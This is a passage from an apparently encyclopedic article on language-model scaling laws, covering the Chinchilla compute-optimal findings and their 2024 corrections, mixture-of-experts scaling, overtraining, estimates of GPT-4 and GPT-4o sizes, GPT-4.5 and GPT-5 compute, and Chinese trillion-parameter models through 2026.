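| Method | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens | Growth in parameters | Growth in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10 times | 10 times |
| Equal-compute runs | 0.49 | 0.51 | 10 times | 10 times |
| Formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 8 times | 12 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 29 times | 3.5 times |

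The split hardly depended on the kind of text. Equal-compute runs gave an exponent for parameters of 0.50 on another collection of web pages and 0.53 on computer code.

A direct comparison also favoured the new estimate. For 10^21 operations, the best model size is about 4.7 billion parameters under the 2020 laws and about 2.9 billion under the training-curve method. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of roughly both sizes, each with that much compute, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

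According to the training curves, a model with 1 billion parameters should have 20 billion tokens, one with 10 billion should have 205 billion, and one with a trillion should have 21 trillion. The ratio therefore stays near 20, and it gives a quick way to find the best size. If a model has N parameters and 20N tokens, its training compute is

6 × N × 20N = 120N²,

so the best N is the square root of compute divided by 120. Gopher took 5.76 × 10^23 operations by DeepMind's count, which gives 69 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

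### Chinchilla against Gopher

Chinchilla had fewer parameters than Gopher (70 billion compared with 280 billion) but trained on more text (1.4 trillion tokens compared with 300 billion). The next table compares their accuracy, in percent, with that of two other large models where scores are available. The MMLU exams cover 57 subjects, and HellaSwag and PIQA test common sense.

| Test | Chinchilla (70 billion) | Gopher (280 billion) | GPT-3 (175 billion) | Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) |
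|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.6 | 60.0 | 43.9 | – |
| BIG-bench, 62 tasks | 65.1 | 54.4 | – | – |
| TriviaQA, with 64 examples | 72.3 | 61.3 | 71.2 | – |
| LAMBADA | 77.4 | 74.5 | 76.2 | 76.6 |
| HellaSwag | 80.8 | 79.2 | 78.9 | 80.2 |
| PIQA | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 82.0 |

Chinchilla's gains over Gopher were large on exams and factual questions but small on common sense. It did better in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Its average MMLU score was also higher than the 63.4% that a group of forecasters had expected the best model to reach by June 2023.

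On the high-school reading test, Chinchilla scored 82.3%, almost 11 points more than Gopher. Megatron-Turing NLG's much lower score is not comparable, because its developers used a different question format. The earlier gap between Megatron-Turing NLG and Gopher may therefore be partly due to the format as well as the training text.

Besides its size and amount of training text, Chinchilla differed from Gopher in having a slightly different tokenizer and mix of text, and a newer optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. The newer optimizer gave better results in small-scale tests. Chinchilla also had four times as much training text, which was more likely to include some test passages, so Hoffmann and colleagues gave more weight to tests such as MMLU, where they thought this was less of a problem. They had only two large models to compare and none of intermediate size. The comparison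 at 10^21 operations is smaller but cleaner, and it supports the same conclusion.

Chinchilla was also much cheaper to use, since it needed about a quarter of Gopher's memory and arithmetic for each token.

### The loss formula

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this equation, in which N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can foresee every word of a text. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training text. These two terms make up the reducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues' laws had no constant term like the 1.69, so they implied that the loss could eventually fall to zero.

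For a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives

1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251 ≈ 2.00.

This is a prediction for DeepMind's text and tokenizer, not the loss OpenAI measured. It is useful because it shows that four fifths of the reducible loss is due to the limited text.

| Model | Loss from limited parameters | Loss from limited text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
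| GPT-3 | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3 with ten times the parameters | 0.028 | 0.251 | 1.97 |
| GPT-3 with ten times the tokens | 0.061 | 0.132 | 1.88 |
| Gopher | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Using ten times as much text or ten times as many parameters would multiply the training compute by ten, but the extra text would lower the loss by 0.12 and the extra parameters would lower it by only 0.03.

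The exponents also show what ten times the compute can achieve if a developer divides it in the best way. At the best split, spending a little more on parameters lowers the loss by exactly as much as spending it on text. For this to stay true as compute grows, both terms must shrink by the same factor. If parameters grow by a factor n and tokens by a factor d, then

n × d = 10 and n^0.34 = d^0.28,

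which gives n ≈ 2.83 and d ≈ 3.53. Each term is then divided by 2.83^0.34 ≈ 1.42, so about 70% of the reducible loss remains and 30% disappears. The next tenfold increase removes 30% of what is left. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute.

### Why the 2020 estimate was different

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the parameters, and developers usually lower it gradually during training, which improves the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues lowered it over about 130 billion tokens for every model. When they measured a model after 10 billion tokens, its learning rate was still high, so its loss was worse than it would have been with a schedule planned for 10 billion tokens.

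Two groups tested this explanation in 2024, and both found that the schedule had little effect on the best split. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), then changed the method step by step. The table shows their results on one collection of web text.

| Method | Exponent for parameters |
|---|---|
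| Close to the 2020 method | 0.84 |
| Also counting the arithmetic in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decline to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the training settings for each model size, with no decline | 0.50 |

The starting figure is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first obtained 0.88, then corrected it to 0.73 to account for the amount of text in each training step.

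The last layer converts a model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of their compute calculations. Omitting it makes the compute estimate too low by about 10% for the larger models in Porian and colleagues' experiments, but by about 90% for the smallest.

Warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. In the 2020 experiments it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Small models should have finished training around that point or earlier, so they needed extra text to get through the warm-up. The best amount of text therefore looked too high at low compute and seemed to grow too slowly as compute increased. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model as many warm-up tokens as it had parameters.

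Their final change was mainly to the amount of text in each training step. With half a million tokens per step, the best small models would have trained for only a few hundred steps. After this correction, the exponent matched DeepMind's even though the learning rate never declined. A declining learning rate does improve the loss, but it cannot explain the difference between the two results.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* reached a similar conclusion mainly by calculation. Leaving embedding tables out of the parameter counts, as in 2020, lowers the counts of small models by a larger proportion. A model with 20 million parameters may have only 10 million outside these tables, while one with 1.05 billion has about a billion, so a roughly 50-fold increase in total parameters is counted as a 100-fold one. When the paper applied the 2020 counting method to losses simulated from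 the Chinchilla formula for the 2020 range of model sizes, the exponent was between 0.74 and 0.78. In an experiment with five tiny models, it was 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the tables.

In both explanations, one cause is that Kaplan and colleagues left out some parameters. Porian and colleagues provide the stronger evidence on how much each cause contributed, because their experiments used about a thousand times as much compute and also identified the warm-up problem.

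### The 2024 correction of the formula

DeepMind's three methods did not agree as well as the exponents suggest. The fitted formula implies a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's compute, not 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced the conflict to the fit. They recovered the size, compute and loss of 245 runs from the positions and colours of dots in a DeepMind chart, set aside five outliers and fitted the equation again:

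loss = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

DeepMind's fitting program stopped before it reached the best values, as the original researchers confirmed. The early stop also explains their implausibly narrow range for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. A range that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. The paper also rounded the token exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the loss from limited text by about 13% for a typical run. With the unrounded values, the original formula predicts a loss of 1.98 for GPT-3 instead of 2.00.

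The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.01 for GPT-3, 1.98 with ten times the parameters and 1.93 with ten times the tokens. More text is still the better choice, but its advantage is smaller than in the original fit. Ten times the compute, split optimally between parameters and tokens, now removes about 34% of the reducible loss. For Gopher's compute, the formula recommends about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, which is close to what Chinchilla had. It also implies that a model with the best proportions could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

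Other checks support a ratio near 20 at this scale. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that DeepMind's listed parameter counts differ by up to 15.2% from those implied by the models' dimensions, but that the ratio is about 20 with either set. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that more flexible statistical methods fit DeepMind's data better than the equation, but they also gave a nearly equal split. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the 2020 and 2022 formulas and predicts losses more accurately in most of its tests.

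Estimates are less certain for much larger models. At 10^26 operations or more, the data of Besiroglu and colleagues are consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. The equal-compute method, which many developers use, can also be biased. The curve of loss against model size is not a true parabola, and the tested sizes may not be centred on the minimum. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to published data from Meta's Llama 3 and found that it overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60%.

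That error would have wasted only about 6.5% of the compute, because the loss changes slowly near the best split between model size and text. Under the corrected formula, training a model half the best size on twice the text wastes about 16%. A developer who wants a smaller model that is cheaper to run can therefore train it well past 20 tokens per parameter with a modest amount of extra compute.

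### Mixture-of-experts models and limited text

The DeepMind experiments used dense models. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and found that compute should be split about equally between model and text for mixture-of-experts models too. The best ratio is different, however. For 10^22 operations, their formulas recommend the following:

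| | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 9.3 billion | 180 billion | 19 |
| Mixture-of-experts model | 5.2 billion | 323 billion | 63 |

The parameter counts are compute divided by six times the number of tokens. The mixture-of-experts design in this comparison had 64 experts per layer and used four of them for each token, plus one shared by all tokens. Its inactive experts give it extra capacity, so it can benefit from more text while doing less arithmetic per token. In a separate test, a model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, matched a dense model with 6.1 billion after both had trained on a trillion tokens, and it used less than a seventh of the compute.

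Using a smaller share of the experts strengthens this effect. Apple's *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) held compute fixed and found that as the active share fell, the best total size rose, while the best active size and the loss fell. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same pattern at five levels of compute. Tencent's *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) also found that the best active share shrinks as total size grows.

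If memory limits the total number of parameters, however, making the active share too small leaves too little arithmetic per token. Even so, *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that mixture-of-experts models can still beat dense ones with the same total parameters. At equal loss, Abnar and colleagues' models with a smaller active share did worse on reading comprehension, so judging them by loss would overstate their ability on that task.

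The Chinchilla formula also assumes that all the text is new. As *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out, it treats a trillion different tokens and ten passes through 100 billion as equivalent. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes a correction in which each further pass is worth less than the one before. With U different tokens and R repeat passes,

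effective tokens = U × (1 + r × (1 − e^(−R/r))),

where r is a constant fitted to experiments. Suppose r is 15 and a developer has 100 billion tokens. Four passes are then worth about 370 billion new tokens, close to the full 400 billion, but 40 passes are worth only about 1.5 trillion instead of 4 trillion. No number of passes could be worth more than 1.6 trillion.

### The models of 2021

The next table shows how oversized the dense models of 2021 were, based on the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter and each model's approximate compute. It includes GPT-3 for comparison.

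| Model | Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Best size for the same compute | Tokens needed at that size | Times too large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 1.7 | 51 billion | 1.0 trillion | 3.4 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 1.7 | 52 billion | 1.0 trillion | 3.4 |
| HyperCLOVA (82B) | 82 billion | 3.7 | 35 billion | 0.7 trillion | 2.3 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 1.1 | 65 billion | 1.3 trillion | 4.3 |
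| Yuan 1.0 | 246 billion | 0.7 | 47 billion | 0.9 trillion | 5.2 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 0.5 | 85 billion | 1.7 trillion | 6.3 |
| PanGu-α | 207 billion | 0.2 | 20 billion | 0.4 trillion | 10 |

These figures are approximate because the best ratio varies somewhat with the text and the tokenizer. But even if the right ratio were 10, GPT-3 would have been 2.4 times too large. Megatron-Turing NLG gained almost nothing from its size. The original formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for both it and Gopher, although Megatron-Turing NLG took 1.7 times as much compute to train.

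Some developers would have needed more text to follow the new advice. OpenAI's filtered web pages held less than half the text a 51-billion-parameter model would have needed, and the PanGu-α team would have had to repeat some of its text. But Inspur had probably collected enough to train a version of Yuan 1.0 with the recommended ratio of text to parameters.

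## Why the leading models shrank after GPT-4, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI's main models grew from 117 million parameters in 2018 to a reported 1.8 trillion with GPT-4 in March 2023. The leading models of the next two years were probably much smaller. Estimates from December 2024 put OpenAI's GPT-4o at about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 400 billion, but neither company has published a figure. As demand for chatbots grew, the cost of running a model became as important as the cost of training it, and developers learned to get better results from smaller models. A few companies still built larger models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in February 2025, but these did not clearly outperform smaller rivals.

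### GPT-4's reported size

OpenAI released GPT-4 without saying how many parameters it had. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) traces the usual figure to two sources. In June 2023 George Hotz, founder of the start-up Comma.ai, said that GPT-4 had eight experts with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. A report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that leaked in July described 16 experts with about 111 billion parameters each and a total of about 1.8 trillion, with two experts processing each token.

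The two accounts differ on the number of experts but give nearly the same total. They may not be independent. Soumith Chintala, a founder of the software project PyTorch, said he might have heard the same figures as Hotz and that people in the field passed such information around.

AIwire (2024) reported that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, gave a similar number in a March 2024 speech, saying that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters. According to Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024), his presentation called the model "GPT-MoE", which many people took to mean GPT-4. OpenAI has not confirmed the figure.

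The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, cites reports that GPT-4 had 280 billion active parameters. This fits the SemiAnalysis description, because two experts would have 222 billion and the shared parts could account for the rest. SemiAnalysis also reported 13 trillion training tokens, so the training compute would be

6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 operations,

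or about 70 times GPT-3's. Reports about the hardware lead to almost the same result. If 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips ran for 90 days at a third of their maximum speed, they did about 2.0 × 10^25 operations. Both calculations rely on unconfirmed reports.

### Inferring size from speed and price

*Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil 2024), written for Epoch AI, is the main source for the claim that models had shrunk. Part of the evidence is that Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, both did better than the original GPT-4 on an index that combines many tests. For models of unknown size, Erdil looked at how fast companies ran them and how much they charged.

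| Model | Output tokens per second | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original) | – | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | up to 55 | $30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 100 to 150 | $10 |

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, explains how size limits speed. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the parameters from memory. An Nvidia H100 chip can read at most 3.3 terabytes per second. A dense model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes if each parameter occupies one byte, so reading it takes

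70 gigabytes / 3.3 terabytes per second ≈ 21 milliseconds.

One chip therefore produces at most 47 tokens per second for each user. But it can use the same reading to calculate a token for each of many users. Up to about 300 users, the arithmetic takes less time than the reading, so an extra user costs almost nothing. With more than 300, everyone's tokens arrive more slowly and the cost per token stops falling. If the chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the minimum cost is about 4 cents per million tokens.

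A company can make a model faster by dividing it among several chips, each of which reads only its share. But the chips have to exchange results about four times in every layer, and these exchanges take longer as the number of chips grows, so every model has a maximum speed however much the company spends. In a simplified calculation, Erdil puts the maximum at 234 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B, using 26 chips, and 56 tokens per second for GPT-4, using 173 chips and assuming the leaked design is correct.

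Speculative decoding can raise these limits. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. In Erdil's fuller calculation, this brings GPT-4's maximum to 106 tokens per second, but only with 460 chips. OpenAI routinely ran GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second, which suggests that it was smaller than GPT-4.

For dense models, the time per token grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. The largest version of Google's PaLM has 68 times as many parameters as the smallest and took 8 times as long per token, close to the square root of 68, which is 8.2. GPT-4o was 1.8 to 2.7 times as fast as GPT-4 Turbo, so by this rule it would have between a third and a seventh as many parameters. This is only a rough guide, because it is possible that neither model is dense.

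A model's price also gives an upper limit on its size, because a company that is not losing money charges at least what the chips cost. Nobody can run a very large model both quickly and cheaply, so speed and price together set a maximum size. They don't set a minimum, because a company can run a small model slowly or charge far more than it costs.

In the 2024 article, Erdil calculated the cost of running GPT-4 and hypothetical smaller versions of it at various speeds, on Nvidia H200 chips at $3 an hour. GPT-4o's speed and price matched a version about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or roughly 200 billion parameters. The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less certain, because a very efficient setup might have run a model as large as the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed, with Sonnet's price just covering the cost. Erdil assumed that Anthropic charged well above cost, which would require a much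 smaller model, and guessed 400 billion parameters.

### How large the error may be

Erdil warned that the GPT-4o estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, so the model could have anywhere from 100 to 400 billion parameters. The true range may be wider, because outsiders do not know how a company runs its models. In Erdil's 2025 calculations, speculative decoding doubles the speed of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second at a similar cost. Someone who applied the square-root rule without knowing this would estimate the model at a quarter of its real size. Storing each parameter in one byte instead of two reduces the cost from $7.33 to $1.31 per million tokens, at a slightly lower speed.

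Sparse models are even harder to measure this way. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, has about 670 billion parameters in total. Erdil calculates that it runs at 116 tokens per second at $1.10 per million, compared with 61 tokens per second at $1.31 for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-V3 is faster and cheaper despite its larger total because it uses far fewer parameters for each token. Erdil based the GPT-4o estimate on scaled-down versions of GPT-4, so if GPT-4o used a smaller share of its parameters for each token than GPT-4 did, its total could be well above 200 billion.

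Researchers have since tried other methods. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated parameter counts from the delay before a model's first token. For open models with more than 3 billion parameters, the estimates were accurate to within 53%.

Two other methods measure how much a model has memorized. In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) asked models for the next word in passages from 37 famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland*. Larger models memorize more of these texts, and the estimates for 19 dense models of known size were all within a factor of two of the true size. The best estimate for GPT-4o was 139 billion parameters, with a minimum of 111 billion. But the method can greatly underestimate the size of sparse models, as when it gave 198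 billion for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion parameters.

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on facts ranging from well known to very obscure. GPT-4 scored 68.6% and GPT-4o scored 65.4%. Among 93 models of known size, those with ten times as many parameters scored about 16 points higher, so the 3.2-point difference suggests that GPT-4 was only about 1.6 times as large as GPT-4o. This is weak evidence against an eightfold reduction, because Li's 90% range for any one model's size runs from 3.2 times smaller to 3.2 times larger than the estimate.

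The two memory tests differ much more on GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model. Nikolić's best estimate is 122 billion parameters and Li's is about 2.2 trillion. GPT-4o was probably smaller than GPT-4, given its speed and price, but the figure of 200 billion is only a rough estimate.

### Overtraining

Erdil gives growing demand as a major reason for the change. Before GPT-4, developers mostly tried to get the best model for a given amount of training compute. But training is a one-time cost, while developers pay to run a model every time someone uses it. When running costs make up much of the total, it is cheaper to overtrain a smaller model, which means training it on more text than the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

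The Chinchilla formula can show the savings. Suppose a developer is choosing between a dense model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, and one with 200 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens. The formula from 2022 gives these losses:

smaller model: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.084 ≈ 1.857

larger model: 1.69 + 0.058 + 0.122 ≈ 1.870

Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, a third as many as training.

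| | 70 billion parameters | 200 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens per parameter | 214 | 20 |
| Predicted loss, 2022 formula | 1.857 | 1.870 |
| Predicted loss, 2024 correction | 1.932 | 1.927 |
| Training compute | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Compute to serve 100 trillion tokens | 1.4 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| Total compute | 2.0 × 10^25 | 4.5 × 10^25 |

The smaller model takes 31% more compute to train, but it makes up the difference after serving about 6 trillion tokens. After 100 trillion, its total compute for training and serving is less than half that of the larger model. The original formula predicts a slightly lower loss for the smaller model and the corrected one predicts a slightly lower loss for the larger, so the two are about equally good at predicting text.

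The prediction for the smaller model is less reliable, because the formula comes from models trained on far fewer tokens per parameter. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), Sardana, Portes and colleagues trained 47 models on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The models kept improving, but formulas fitted only at ordinary ratios overestimated how much the extra text helped at extreme ones. The researchers still concluded that a developer expecting about a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer than the Chinchilla ratio suggests.

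Meta's models are an example of overtraining. The company trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens in 2023 and Llama 3 70B on about 15 trillion in 2024, so training compute rose more than sevenfold while the number of parameters stayed the same.

### Distillation and other causes

Developers can also improve a small model by distillation, which means training it to imitate a larger one. The larger model can write text for the smaller one to learn from. If the developer can see the larger model's probabilities, the smaller one can learn to match those too. Ordinary training text shows only that "chocolate" followed "I really like", but a large model might give "chocolate" a probability of 0.2, "music" 0.1 and "dogs" 0.05. The small model then learns about several plausible continuations from one example. Erdil thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet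 from larger models, though neither company had said so.

Erdil also mentions the Chinchilla correction, but it probably explains less of the decline in model size after GPT-4 than growing demand does. If the leaked figures are right, GPT-4 was already trained on about 46 tokens per active parameter, well above the Chinchilla ratio.

Longer reasoning gave companies another reason to want fast models. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. If a model writes ten tokens of reasoning for every token the user sees, a 300-token answer requires 3,300 tokens in total. At 50 tokens per second, the user waits 66 seconds instead of 6. A smaller model shortens the wait and makes each reasoning token cheaper.

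The last cause on Erdil's list is synthetic data, text that models generate for training. Producing good synthetic text can take a lot of compute, for instance if developers have a model attempt a problem many times and keep only the best attempts. Developers can therefore use more compute for training without adding parameters.

tmychow puts more weight on the later stages of training. By this account, models from mid-2024 such as GPT-4o matched or beat GPT-4 at a quarter to an eighth of its size because developers finished pretraining with better text, then trained the models on examples of following instructions and on human and AI ratings of their answers. These explanations are compatible with Erdil's, and without the companies' records it is hard to say how much each contributed.

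### Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Behemoth

Some developers continued to build larger models. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, in July 2024 after training it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This comes to

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations,

or about 1.7 times the estimate for GPT-4. Llama 3.1 405B had less than a quarter of GPT-4's reported total parameters but more active ones, so whether it was larger than GPT-4 depends on the measure.

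In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, a mixture-of-experts model with nearly 2 trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active. Meta was still training it but had already used it to distill Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts Behemoth's training compute at more than three times GPT-4's, but notes that Behemoth did not clearly beat other companies' best models.

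### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (OpenAI, 2025) calls it the company's largest model but does not give a parameter count. tmychow says that it used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, or roughly 2 × 10^26 operations. A tenfold increase fits the half step in the version number, since OpenAI staff said in a podcast that a full step, such as from GPT-3 to GPT-4, meant a hundredfold increase. No single cluster of chips was large enough, so OpenAI trained the model across several.

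The next table gives OpenAI's own results, in percent. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o answer without a reasoning stage, while o3-mini is a small reasoning model.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 62.5 | 38.2 | 15.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 71.4 | 53.6 | 79.7 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 36.7 | 9.3 | 87.3 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.0 | 30.7 | 61.0 |
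| Freelance programming tasks (SWE-Lancer) | 32.6 | 23.3 | 10.8 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test in the table, and people comparing the two models' answers preferred GPT-4.5's between 57% and 63% of the time, depending on the kind of request. It had broader factual knowledge than GPT-4o or o3-mini, but o3-mini was much cheaper and far ahead in mathematics. According to Lockwood, GPT-4.5 cost $150 per million output tokens, ten times as much as the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT. OpenAI said at the launch that it might not keep offering the model to outside developers, and about six weeks later it announced plans to withdraw it.

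### Diminishing returns or progress on trend

Some observers saw GPT-4.5 as evidence that pretraining was reaching its limits. Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) said that increasing model size and training data had begun to bring diminishing returns, so developers had turned to reasoning. Lockwood called the model "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws" and cited a comment by OpenAI staff that they were now limited more by data than by compute. In the same discussion, however, the staff expected many small improvements in how efficiently models learn from data, and saw no reason to predict a hard limit.

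Smaller competitors strengthened the case against GPT-4.5. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in many areas. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took less than 10^26 operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet could also use reasoning, and GPT-4.5's knowledge cutoff was October 2023. The Decoder suggested that GPT-4.5 had missed later advances in synthetic data. If so, its shortcomings are weaker evidence against the value of size.

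OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told Big Technology that GPT-4.5 was an experiment in scaling pretraining and that reasoning was a second way to scale. To check whether the gains from pretraining had slowed, tmychow compared the test scores of eight Llama 3 models, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, with their pretraining compute. Meta released all eight within eight months, so differences in method should have mattered little. GPT-4.5's scores roughly matched or slightly exceeded the trend extended to its compute.

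By this reading, GPT-4.5 disappointed people because they compared it not with the original GPT-4 but with GPT-4o and the reasoning models, which already had two years of other improvements. The comparison with Llama is imperfect, though, because test scores also depend on training after pretraining, which differed between Meta and OpenAI and had improved since GPT-4. Loss figures, some of which were published in 2026, are more direct evidence of what pretraining achieves.

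The two readings are partly compatible. Under the Chinchilla formula, a tenfold increase in compute removes only about a third of the reducible loss, so a model can follow the trend exactly and still improve only modestly for a very high price. GPT-4.5's results show that more pretraining still helped, especially with factual knowledge, but that reasoning training brought larger gains for much less money in mathematics and some kinds of programming.

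### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute

GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first main GPT model to use less than its predecessor. OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model.

Part of the explanation is a change in post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Until 2024, developers typically spent about a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Reasoning models changed this because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, made extra post-training much more useful. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that o1's reasoning training probably used less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o.

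Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could cut the pretraining to $20 million and still spend $2 million on post-training. The estimate is based on limited data. The saving varies by task and probably does not apply to factual knowledge, where GPT-4.5 was strongest.

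OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5 and made an even better model, but Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too long. Reinforcement learning requires the model to attempt many problems, which is slower and more expensive with a large model, and OpenAI would have needed more experiments and suitable problems. Anthropic's models were ahead of OpenAI's at programming, which put OpenAI under pressure to release something soon, so it put as much post-training as it could into a smaller model.

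The estimate covers only each model's final training, not the experiments before it. Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall than developing GPT-4.5.

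## Chinese models of more than a trillion parameters, 2025 to 2026

The largest Chinese models grew while the main American ones were probably shrinking. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. Both are mixture-of-experts models that use about 4% to 6% of their parameters for each token. Chinese developers had announced models of this size in 2021, but the new ones were trained on far more text, and anyone can download them and compare them with the best American models.

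### From DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters. In nearly all its layers, a router chooses 8 of 256 small experts for each token, and another expert processes every token. Other developers enlarged this design. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, has the same number of layers and a similar form of attention, but 384 experts per layer instead of 256. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 1.04 trillion total parameters, 54% more than DeepSeek-V3, and 32.6 billion active ones, 13% fewer. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max also passed a trillion parameters in 2025.

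DeepSeek released a larger and a smaller successor in April 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, 13 billion of them active. Moonshot retook the record for the largest open-weight model with Kimi K3 on July 16. Moonshot did not disclose the number of active parameters at launch, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, but gave it as 104 billion later that month in its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters in total.

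Genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains that Moonshot built a larger model because it thought developers of open models had improved their reinforcement learning quickly while keeping the models at around a trillion parameters. Moonshot reasoned that if everyone applied similar methods to models of similar size, the results would converge and the gap to the best closed models would widen. DeepSeek had put more of its effort into making long inputs more efficient to process.

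Moonshot followed K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its parameters on November 4. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November but kept its parameters private, as Bloomberg reported.

These models are multilingual, whereas the large Chinese models of 2021 were built mainly for Chinese. Moonshot translated mathematical texts from other languages into English to train K2, and DeepSeek tested V4 on factual questions in both English and Chinese. V4-Pro scored highest in Upstage's comparison of models on Korean office tasks.

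### Many small experts

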